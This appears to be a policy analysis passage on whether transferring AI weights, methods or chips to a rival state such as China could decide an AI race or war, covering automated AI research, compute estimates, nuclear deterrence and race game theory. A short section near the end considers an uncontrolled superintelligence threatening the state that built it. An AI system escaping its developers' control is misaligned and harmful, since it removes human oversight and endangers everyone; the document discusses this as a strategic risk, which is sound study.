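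A critic can accept the third point but object that only experiments near the size of the best models count. Forethought answers that algorithms have kept improving over the past decade even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, as training runs grew much faster than the supply of chips. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, in which large experiments are indispensable, but a weaker one against a moderate version, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same years and may have made up for the missing experiments.

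There is also some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on ever larger computers, whoever does the experiments. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. If the number of chips were fixed, the slower rate could be the relevant one. Using it in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation lowers r from 0.6 to 0.2. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large computers because they expected computers to get larger. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might start to find algorithms that don't need larger computers.

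Forethought concludes that a shortage of computing power probably won't stop an acceleration at the start, but could well stop it after software has improved a thousandfold or more. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. If the severe version of the objection is right, r would eventually fall towards zero and φ towards 1 − β, which is 0.75 when β is 0.25. A small lead would then slowly fade.

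### What the laboratories report

Some of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies doing it. Only they can observe it directly, but they also sell the AI systems involved and choose which figures to publish.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, which is why it also published the internal figures on code and research decisions.

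AI can do a large share of the work in AI research without making the research much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it. If writing code takes half of the time in a research project and AI reduces that time to nothing, the project takes half as long. Further improvement in writing code won't make it any faster, so the next gain has to come from reviewing, planning or running experiments.

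OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, agent use grew across these phases between January and August 2026, and success rates generally rose, but the agents rarely did high-level planning. The Rundown AI points out that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with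 an uncertain outcome. OpenAI also published a figure of 3.1 workdays for its agents' work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

These reports support the view that research effort is responding more strongly to AI capability. They don't show that the response has passed 15% per index point, because none of them measures how much faster algorithms improve as a result. People still choose the research directions at both companies, so the situation is much closer to the one Cunningham and colleagues describe than to the one Forethought describes. That could change within a couple of years if OpenAI meets its target.

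### What the estimates imply for a small lead

When AI technology improves tenfold, a small lead changes by a factor of 10^(φ−1). If the technology in question is algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold improvement is worth about 15 points on the Epoch index. For different values of r and β, the results are:

| r | β | φ | Factor by which a small lead changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
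| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

A 1% lead would shrink to 0.4% in the first case and grow to 3.2% in the last. The first row uses the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues as φ, which is correct only if β is 1, and they do not estimate β separately. If β is 0.25, Forethought's median value, their estimate implies that leads fade slowly, while Forethought's own median implies that leads grow slowly. The two sides' central estimates therefore differ much less in what they imply for a modest head start than in whether they imply that AI progress will sustain its own acceleration.

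A φ of 1.5 is hard to get from a fully automated research loop. The most favourable combination of values in Forethought's simulations gives 1.43, and only until the easy improvements run out. But φ could average about 1.5 during the transition to automation. If software progress becomes eight times as fast while software improves a hundredfold, φ averages about 1.45. If the follower automates its own research on reaching the same level, a small lead grows in proportion to the pace of progress, so it also becomes eight times as large. This happens even if φ drops below 1 immediately afterwards. A state considering a concession therefore has more reason to worry about how abruptly automation will speed up research than about whether the loop will be self-sustaining once automation is complete.

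The ideal test would hold a developer's chips and staff fixed while its algorithms improved tenfold, then measure whether they were improving 0.4 times or 3.2 times as fast as before. No company would agree to stop growing for that long. A more practical test would be a randomised trial of how research effort responds to AI capability, the link that Cunningham and colleagues find hardest to estimate. An AI company could give some research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with equal computing for experiments, and compare how much each group reduces the cost of training a model to a fixed standard. A difference of more than 15% per index point would put r above 1 if the return to research is 1, and about 7% would be enough if the return is 2.1. The company would need to repeat the trial with each new model, because the response is probably changing.

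## What a recipient needs besides the transferred capability

A state that obtains a rival's best AI model still has to supply the chips, staff and data to use and improve it. China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, so even with a complete copy of American AI, it would probably match the United States only briefly. That could change if China put most of its chips into a single project, or if AI progress came to depend more on building factories than on writing software.

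### Chips, staff and data

A recipient of a model that can do research also needs computing power, which limits how many copies it can run as automated researchers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that China can train competitive models because it can give enough computing power to a few high-priority projects. China's limited total computing power restricts how many models it can train at once and how widely it can deploy them. A recipient in this position could have a model as good as the giver's but far fewer automated researchers.

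Experiments and training need chips too, and some chips are much better for this than others. RAND estimates that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. The software for Chinese chips is also worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. Whether automated researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments is still in dispute. If they can't, a recipient with too few chips would gain little from more automated researchers.

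Skilled staff may be the easiest of these inputs to replace. The United States has more of the top talent, according to TIME, though Brundage and Werner think China has more than enough engineers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI systems can provide some of the expertise a thief needs, including how to host a stolen model. A transferred model can therefore do some of the work the recipient would otherwise need staff for. As AI becomes able to do more of the research, the recipient's own engineers matter less and its chips matter more.

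A recipient that has a model's weights can also use the model to generate as much training data as the recipient's chips allow. Forethought expects AI companies to be able to produce all the data they need to automate their own research. Chip design is harder to automate, partly because individual researchers hold much of the knowledge and pass it on to apprentices. A transferred model would have that knowledge only if it had learned it before the transfer.

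China is well supplied with electricity. It has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and TIME suggests this could become critical if China's stock of chips grows. Money is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

### How much computing power each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. Other estimates of China's share differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and gives about an eighth. The United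 States could therefore have about six to fourteen times as much AI computing power as China.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter, measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the arithmetic that Nvidia's H100 chip can do. Its total for China is 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and comes from four sources:

| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
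|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad over a network | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

More than half of the total is rented or smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips outside China, so rented chips, the largest item in the table, are a capability concession that the United States is already making. Tolerated smuggling is another concession. Epoch AI has a higher estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000 H100-equivalents, but the true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

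These totals probably exaggerate China's difficulty in running finished models, because running them often depends more on how fast memory delivers data than on arithmetic. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips. The totals count each as 0.15 H100-equivalents, yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running models. If each counted as one H100, China's total would be 4.1 million instead of 2.8 million. China's chip shortage is therefore worse for training and experiments than for running copies.

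Without imports, China's position will probably get worse. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's usable supply of this memory in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11%.

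### Comparing three transfers

**Weights alone** give the recipient a one-time, partial gain in technology. The recipient can use the model in its research but has to train a successor with its own methods. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models up to October 2025 and about four months behind in 2026. If a state can download an equally good model four months later, a transfer of weights saves it only about four months, provided that developers keep publishing weights.

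**Weights with training methods** also raise the recipient's level once, but can bring it up to the giver's. The recipient can then build successors as well as the giver could on the day of the transfer. Its input factor k stays the same, so a recipient with fewer chips immediately starts to fall behind again.

**Chips** raise k, but the gain lasts only if the supply continues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would roughly double China's total computing power, as estimated by ChinaTalk. It would also equal about a fifth of the American stock. But the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter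 has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the American stock grows at that rate, the same shipment will equal 8% of it after a year and 3% after two.

Rented chips raise k until the owner ends the rental, so they are easier to take back than weights. The recipient still keeps any technology it developed with them.

A rough calculation shows how these transfers compare over time. Suppose that China starts at the level the United States had seven months ago and has a seventh as many chips. Suppose also that chips account for half of research effort, that staff and data are equal, and that inputs on both sides grow 2.5-fold a year. China's k is then lower by a factor of √7.2, or about 2.7. The table shows how many months later China reaches each American level if it learns nothing more from the United States:

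| American level | No transfer | Complete copy of American AI and methods | Twice as many chips, lastingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 months | 0 months | 8 months |
| In 6 months | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| In 1 year | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| In 2 years | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| In the long run | 13 | 13 | 8 |

The copy is much more valuable at first, but the chips are worth more within a year. These figures are the same for any feedback exponent φ, because both states go through the same levels and differ only in how fast they supply the inputs. The figures depend on the assumed importance of chips. If research effort depended on chips alone, the long-run lag without a transfer would be about 26 months. A 6-month lag could also matter much more than a 13-month lag does today if AI were improving much faster by then.

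### Could a transfer let China overtake?

In the earlier derivation, a small transfer could decide the race if φ was above 1 and the recipient had more inputs than the giver. But national figures show that China has less computing power than the United States. Even with equal technology, American AI would grow 2.7 times as fast as China's. If φ were 1.5, China would need technology about seven times as advanced as America's to grow as fast. The United States couldn't provide that, since it can transfer only the technology it has. If φ were below 1, China would end up behind with or without the transfer.

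The comparison looks different for individual projects. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, notes that companies and other users in both countries divide up the chips. It estimates that OpenAI has 5–10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also finds that much AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or even take the lead if it pooled its chips better than the United States did.

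Suppose that China put its entire 10% into one project and the leading American developer had 5%. With twice as many chips and otherwise equal inputs, the Chinese project's k would be about 1.4 times the American developer's. If φ were 1.5, the Chinese project would overtake as long as its technology was at least half as advanced. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as estimated, a developer seven months behind is at 53% of the leader's level, and one eight months behind is at 48%. A transfer that moved the Chinese project forward by a single month could therefore decide which of them eventually led.

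As in the earlier derivation, a small concession is decisive with these more realistic numbers, but only under a narrow combination of circumstances. If φ were 1.2 or less, the pooled Chinese project would overtake without any transfer. With φ at 1.5 and a seven-month lag, it would overtake only after both projects had improved more than a hundredfold. The American government could also pool chips, which would restore the national ratio of seven to one.

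Pooling would also be hard. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total is rented chips abroad, and ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use these for large-scale training. The chips inside China vary in type and are spread across many places. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI. Still, a government can probably merge projects faster than it can build a chip industry, so it would be unwise to judge a concession by how the recipient divides its chips today.

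### How the kind of explosion changes what is scarce

Existing chips matter most if better software drives AI progress. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also considers what would happen if AI improved the design of chips, and if AI and robots built more of them. It expects AI to take over the software work first and the factory work last. Each type of explosion in the table adds a feedback loop to the one above it:

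| Type of explosion | What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress would accelerate | Who would have power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Software | Months, to train a model | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| AI-technology | Software and chip design | Many months, to make a stock of new chips | About 75% | Also US allies that supply the chip industry |
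| Full-stack | Software, chip design and chip production | Years, to build chip factories | About 90% | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

The probabilities are rough and leave out obstacles such as regulation or war. They are higher further down because each type can draw on more feedback than the one above it and has more room for improvement. Forethought estimates that software could increase effective computing power by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and that all three loops together could increase it by about 23.

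In a software explosion, a transfer of model weights would help China, but it would lack the chips to make full use of them. If the explosion went far enough, power could end up with one country or even one company. Better chip designs might not help China much either, because it can't make the most advanced chips. Epoch AI expects export controls on lithography machines, which print the circuits, to keep Chinese chips at a density equivalent to 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. In an AI-technology explosion, these machines could therefore be a more important concession than a finished model.

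A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly. Forethought thinks China might do well because it has a strong industrial base and permissive regulation. China would then have the factories and energy, and might lack only AI good enough to run and improve them, which a copy of an American model could provide. China's k could later exceed America's, and weights that would have advanced it by a few months in a software explosion could help it overtake America.

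The United States would have more time to respond, since factories take years to build. But it might have made the concession long before, when chips still limited what China could do with the model. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that software would improve about a thousandfold and then slow down, after which industry would drive most of the progress. A government that expected this would have to judge a weights transfer by China's likely industrial strength several years later as well as by its current chip shortage.

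### How long leads have lasted

Chinese language models have been seven months behind American ones on average, TIME reports, citing Epoch AI. On cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, compared with the three to four months that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in general. Individual models hold the lead for even less time. The top model on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. Most of these changes were presumably among American developers, given how far behind Chinese models have usually been, and some probably reflect only differences in release timing.

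A steady lag can occur whether or not φ is above 1, so it isn't evidence that leads don't compound. With equal inputs, the lag stays constant in every regime, and if both states' inputs grow at the same rate, it approaches the same value for any φ. Telling the regimes apart would require measuring whether, with constant inputs, the leader's percentage gain during the lag was rising.

China's lag is also shorter than its shortage of chips suggests. The measured lag is seven months, but the calculation above gives 12 to 13 months for a country that learns nothing from the leader. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that ten times the computing power is worth a lead of one to two years. Better pooling can't explain the difference, since DeepSeek has perhaps a fifth to a tenth as much computing power as OpenAI. Copying is a more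 likely explanation, since most advances made in one country quickly reach the other, as Astral Codex Ten also observes. If so, the present lag is a poor guide to how far ahead the leader would get if it stopped publishing and protected its models better.

Comparisons of public models may also understate a laboratory's lead. They date a capability from the release of a model that has it, but the developer can use that model in its own research before then. If a leader tests its models internally for three months and a follower releases its own immediately, a public lag of four months is an actual lag of seven. A leader could also keep its best research model private indefinitely, and then its lead wouldn't show in the comparison at all. If instead the follower holds its models back, the comparison may overstate the lead. For a giver worried about automated research, the relevant comparison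 is between the models each side uses internally.

### When two countries' research forms one loop

If advances spread between two countries, the feedback loop may run through both. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (September 2026) models this with a reproduction number for each research organisation or bloc, which works like the r in the economists' estimates. The effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

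A network of blocs can exceed 1 even if every bloc on its own is below it. Suppose each of two blocs has a reproduction number of 0.8, and each also gains 0.35 from an improvement in the other. If both improve by 1, each then improves by 0.8 because of its own work and by 0.35 because of the other's. That makes 1.15, so their joint progress sustains itself. For two blocs with reproduction numbers a and b, and transfers of strength m in one direction and n in the other, the number for the network is:

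R = (a + b)/2 + √(((a − b)/2)² + mn)

Transfers affect R only through the product mn. If technology flows in just one direction, mn is 0 and R equals the larger of a and b. A one-way concession, even a continuous one, can't push the network over the threshold, because the recipient's improvements never return to the giver. A single transfer of weights can't either, because it raises the recipient's level without creating a lasting link. A continuing two-way exchange could, for example if both countries published their research or regularly copied each other's models.

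Crossing the threshold in this way doesn't make small leads grow. Suppose only the first bloc improves by 1. In the next cycle, it improves by 0.8 and the other by 0.35, then by about 0.76 and 0.56 in the cycle after that. The total rises from 1 to 1.15 to 1.32, while the difference falls from 1 to 0.45 to 0.20. The links between the blocs that make their joint progress self-sustaining also erode the lead. Unequal blocs may keep a gap, but the example shows that self-sustaining acceleration worldwide is not enough to make a small concession decisive. For a lead to grow between two similar blocs, the feedback within each bloc has to exceed 1 by more than the feedback it receives from the other.

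The numbers in the two-bloc calculation are illustrative, chosen to match the paper's "global competition" scenario. In that scenario, each bloc is below the threshold, and transfers between the leading blocs raise the network's reproduction number to about 1.15. This value follows from assumed strengths for the blocs' own feedback and for the links between them, and the paper describes all of its strategic parameters as illustrative. The paper does prove the general result that links can take a network over the threshold when no member is over it alone. The proof assumes that transfers are instant, whereas the scenario has a one-year delay. The difference probably doesn't matter, because in the paper's model of a single developer a delay slows the amplification without moving the threshold.

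The simulated dates depend even more on assumptions. Under global competition, AI reaches the paper's threshold for AGI after 9.0 years and its threshold for superintelligence 4.4 years later. In an "open ecosystem" with stronger links but less research effort, AGI takes 9.8 years and superintelligence another 2.8. The scenarios differ in effort, links and delay, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference in timing comes from openness. The paper also places AGI halfway to a fixed limit on AI capability and sets the rate of progress so that AI would get there in 2050 without feedback.

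Nobody seems to have measured how strongly American and Chinese AI research are linked. China's short lag, despite its shortage of chips, suggests that it gains a lot from American advances. There is far less evidence about how much American developers gain in return. Unless those gains are substantial, the two countries' research would not form a loop.

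## From more capable AI to power over a rival state

The derivation of how a concession affects the odds of war assumed that AI alone decides wars. In practice, a state has to turn better AI into something that can hurt or outproduce a rival, such as malware, weapons or factories. That takes time, and the rival's own AI keeps improving in the meantime. The rival may also have nuclear weapons that work as well as before. A large lead in AI can therefore have very little effect on p(x), the probability of winning a war.

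### The claimed routes

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two levels of military superiority that AI might provide. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove those deterrents, leaving the rivals at the holder's mercy.

Suggested routes to subnuclear dominance include much better drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would have to find its rival's nuclear submarines, track its mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles the rival fired in return. Another route is economic. If AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, a country's output will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it.

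The list has no build times. The times below are rough guesses, based on what each route needs in the physical world:

| Route | What the leader has to build or deploy | Time needed once the AI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Malware for many different systems, and access to the rival's networks | Weeks to a year |
| Drones in decisive numbers | Factories, parts, and bases within range | One to several years |
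| Tracking mobile launchers | Near-constant surveillance, and missiles that arrive before the launcher moves | Months if existing satellites are good enough, otherwise years |
| Finding submarines | Sensors across large areas of ocean, and weapons close to every submarine | Years |
| Missile defence | Large numbers of interceptors and sensors | Many years |
| Economic outgrowth | Chips, power stations, robots and factories | Several years to decades |

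Cyberattacks are the fastest route because they need little besides software. Anthropic's estimate that a government could deploy new cyber capabilities within weeks seems plausible for networks it has already broken into. Disabling a whole country's infrastructure would take longer, since thousands of separate organisations run it and the attacker can't rehearse the full attack.

At the slow end, *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the Columbia class, the next American submarine to carry nuclear missiles. Construction of the first one began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Eleven years is probably near the upper limit, because these submarines are among the most complicated weapons anyone builds and the United States is building them in peacetime. AI could speed up design, but shipyards would still have to make and test the parts.

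*Superintelligence Strategy* answers that superintelligence would speed up all military innovation at once. The paper compares a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But a leader in AI would start with designs rather than the finished weapons the Conquistadors had.

Economic outgrowth is the route that gives a rival the most time to react. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a leader probably could not gain a decisive advantage by pulling away gradually, because its rivals would see it coming and could intervene, and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders. A poorer rival would also still have its nuclear weapons.

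### Whether nuclear forces would survive

The best reason to think nuclear forces would survive an AI lead is that an attack on them has to be almost perfect. Delaney notes that a state can keep its nuclear command systems entirely off outside networks. He also expects that swarms of tiny drones, used to block missile launchers with small explosions, would miss some launchers and leave perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

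Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is about 5%. At 99.9% per warhead, there is still a 26% chance that at least one survives. That risk may be enough to deter an attack. As *The Manhattan Trap* puts it, the United States might ultimately win an all-out war with China but is unwilling to risk losing a major city.

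A state that fears for its deterrent can also respond fairly cheaply by automating launch decisions. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent, and that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would make a disarming attack less attractive, but would probably raise the risk of accidental war. Rendall and colleagues do allow that delegating decisions to AI could make those decisions more rational.

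The calculation with 300 warheads assumes independent failures, but if many weapons depend on the same communications or software, one flaw could disable them all. Slow construction also hurts the defender. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that if AI speeds up science considerably, a state that needs a decade to modify its strategic forces might be unable to stay ahead of new ways to defeat them. The state may not even have a credible fix for the weaknesses that AI finds.

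The attacker also doesn't need certainty. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the value a prize must have before a nuclear first strike breaks even:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the probability that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the cost of the strike itself. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize must be worth 102 when π is 50%, 12 when π is 90%, and 2 when π is 99%. AI can therefore weaken deterrence greatly without making a disarming strike certain to work.

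The same paper argues that this kind of deterrence disappears in a race to AGI because the loser has no second strike. That conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that the first state with AGI dominates its rival in every domain. If the loser's nuclear forces survive, D still matters after the race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the mere impression that a rival can locate one's warheads and submarines would undermine deterrence, even if the forces were actually safe. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack has already compromised it. The state might then refuse terms it would have accepted had it known, which is Fearon's problem of private information.

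Nuclear forces seem likely to survive the first year or two of an AI lead, because most of the means of neutralising them don't exist yet. Their survival over ten years is much harder to predict.

While nuclear arsenals survive, an all-out war would probably destroy too much for any jump in the odds of winning to meet Powell's condition for war. The leader could still get its way in disputes that neither side considers worth a nuclear war, and a capability concession could badly hurt the state that made it in those disputes.

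Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which leaves a state almost no chance of failing, from an "overwhelming" one, which also lets it succeed with almost no losses. A state whose advantage is only decisive might leave its rival alone, because a confrontation would divert resources from the state's own rapid growth, deprive it of the gains from trade, and perhaps put its cities at risk.

### The lag against the conversion time

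The conversion time is how long a leader needs to turn a new AI capability into usable power. Suppose the leader reaches some capability in January, the lag is 4 months, and the conversion time for a new weapon is 12 months. The follower has equally good AI by May, eight months before the weapon is ready. When the weapon enters service, the follower's engineers are working with better AI than the leader used to design it, so the leader has lost its advantage before it could use it. If the lag is instead 12 months and the conversion time is 4, the weapon is ready in May and the leader has eight months to use it before the follower has equally good AI.

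This comparison assumes that the follower can counter the weapon as soon as it has the same AI. If the counter also takes time to build, the leader's window of advantage is:

window = lag + time to build the counter − conversion time

If the counter takes as long to build as the weapon, the window equals the lag, however slow the weapon was to build. A long conversion time therefore protects the follower only when the weapon is quicker to counter than to build. Nuclear deterrence is the extreme case, because the follower's counter is already in place. Cyberattacks may take longer to counter than to build. AI that can find a flaw can often help repair it, but the operators of power grids and hospitals may take months to install the repair. With a lag of 4 months, a conversion time of 2 months and a repair time of 6 months, the leader has a window of 8 months.

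A small concession matters most when it pushes the lag below the conversion time. Take a conversion time of 12 months, an immediate counter, and a concession that shortens the lag by 2 months:

| Lag before the concession | Lag afterwards | Window before | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 18 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 13 months | 11 months | 1 month | None |
| 6 months | 4 months | None | None |

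If the weapon can disarm a rival within days, a six-month window is about as good as an eight-month one, so the giver loses very little from the first concession. The second takes away everything it would have won with the weapon, and the third takes away nothing more, at least by this route. So p(x) jumps in a way that can make bargaining fail, even though AI capability itself changes smoothly. Economic outgrowth produces no such jump, because a leader gains more the longer it stays ahead.

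Nobody knows the conversion time, so the giver's estimated chance of winning a war falls gradually as the lag shrinks, instead of dropping all at once. Suppose the giver thinks that any conversion time between 6 and 30 months is equally likely. If the lag is in that range, shortening it by 2 months reduces the chance that a window exists by 2/24, or about 8 percentage points. If a window would raise the giver's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, the concession lowers its overall chance by about 0.04. This is far below Powell's threshold of 0.25 for a war that destroys 20% of the stakes, but above his threshold of 0.02 for one that destroys 2%.

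Chinese models have recently been about four to seven months behind American ones. Of the routes in the first table, only a cyberattack clearly turns more capable AI into power over a rival that quickly. If the United States protected its advances so well that the lag grew to a year or more, it might have time to use other routes too. A concession that restored the old lag would then weaken its position more than the same concession does now.

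Faster AI progress doesn't lengthen the lag between states with equal inputs, but it could shorten the conversion time if AI became good at running laboratories and factories. It might also help the follower build a counter sooner.

### Narrow and broad capability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which affects the wider economy. The feedback loop in AI research runs only through narrow capability, so it can produce self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms while progress in everything else slows down.

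How far broad capability keeps up depends on how much of each algorithmic improvement carries over to it. Let θ be the percentage by which this carry-over changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. Algorithms accelerate on their own if φ is above 1, but broad capability does so only if:

φ + θ > 1

For example, let φ be 1.2 and θ be −0.3, so the carry-over weakens as algorithms improve. After a tenfold improvement, algorithmic efficiency grows 58% faster than at the start, and broad capability grows 21% more slowly. If two states have equal inputs, a small lead changes in proportion to the growth rate, so the leader's percentage lead in algorithms grows by 58% while its lead in broad capability shrinks by 21%. A giver that watched only the recipient's AI research would think the concession was becoming more dangerous, even though its military effect was fading.

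Cunningham and colleagues plausibly suggest that the carry-over could weaken because many practical abilities need data that is hard to get. AI improves more easily at tasks whose results it can check quickly. They expect a narrow acceleration in software, mathematics and perhaps computational chemistry, with slow progress in messier fields.

Breaking into computer systems is one of the easily checked tasks, since an attack on a test system either works or doesn't. A narrow acceleration in such tasks would therefore strengthen cyberattack, which is already the fastest military route from more capable AI to power over a rival. It would help much less with drone production or the search for submarines.

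But narrow progress might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system could discover algorithms that learn from very little data and keep learning during use. Progress could then quickly become broad. They also warn that small differences in technical skill between countries could lead to large differences in power. A state that transfers AI because it believes the AI is useful only for research is assuming that no such algorithms will be discovered.

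### When nobody controls the system

So far, the state that builds the AI has been able to direct it. If it loses control, the AI's capability gives no state power. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that people who expect superintelligence to defeat any military must also accept that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the country that built it. Delaney notes that an uncontrolled American superintelligence is no better for a rival than one America controls. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that even a controlled system might mainly empower the few people who run it, who could use it against their own government.

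Its model of whether states race or hold back gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state then does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. A state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Racing alone gives a state much less than mutual restraint does, so a concession matters mostly by changing what each side expects the other to do.

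Another example in the paper shows how a concession could backfire. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, China has a 20% chance of building it. The United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back if China's chance were 8%. A concession that raised China's chance from 8% to 12% would lead the United States to take a 10% risk it would otherwise have avoided.

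In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider how such choices depend on the gap between the two states. Each state either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C. Racing improves a state's chance of winning against a rival that pauses, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

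In a mutual race, the size of C does not affect the value of a lead, because the risk of catastrophe is the same whichever state wins. If W is 1, winning is worth 0.85 more than losing. If the giver pauses and the recipient races, the difference is 1 + 0.15C, because a win by the recipient also brings the risk of catastrophe. With C at 3, that is 1.45. A giver that pauses therefore loses more by conceding to a reckless rival when the technology is dangerous. It would make no difference which racing state won only if no state that raced could control the technology.

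A concession also changes the gap, and so may change what both states do. With W at 1 and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds:

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses even if the follower races | A mutual pause is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | if C is above 1.4 | if C is above 3.6 |
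| 73% | if C is above 4.3 | if C is above 2.8 |
| 50% | if C is above 8.9 | if C is above 1.6 |

Suppose C is 3 and the gap is wide, as in the top row. The leader pauses and the follower races on alone, hoping to overtake. If a concession reduces the leader's chance of winning to 73%, a mutual pause becomes stable, because a follower with a better chance has less to gain from cutting corners, but a mutual race is now stable too.

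If C is 4, the same concession makes things worse. With the wide gap, the only stable outcome is that both states pause, but with the narrower gap they could end up in a race. If C is 1, they race in all three cases. A small change in C can therefore reverse the effect of a concession, and nobody knows how to measure C.

Restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. At parity, lowering the winner's advantage (W) from 1 to 0.7 reduces the threshold for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Nuclear forces that survived an AI lead would lower W, since the winner could not make the loser completely dependent. A limitation of the model is that each state chooses only once, so neither can respond to what the other does.

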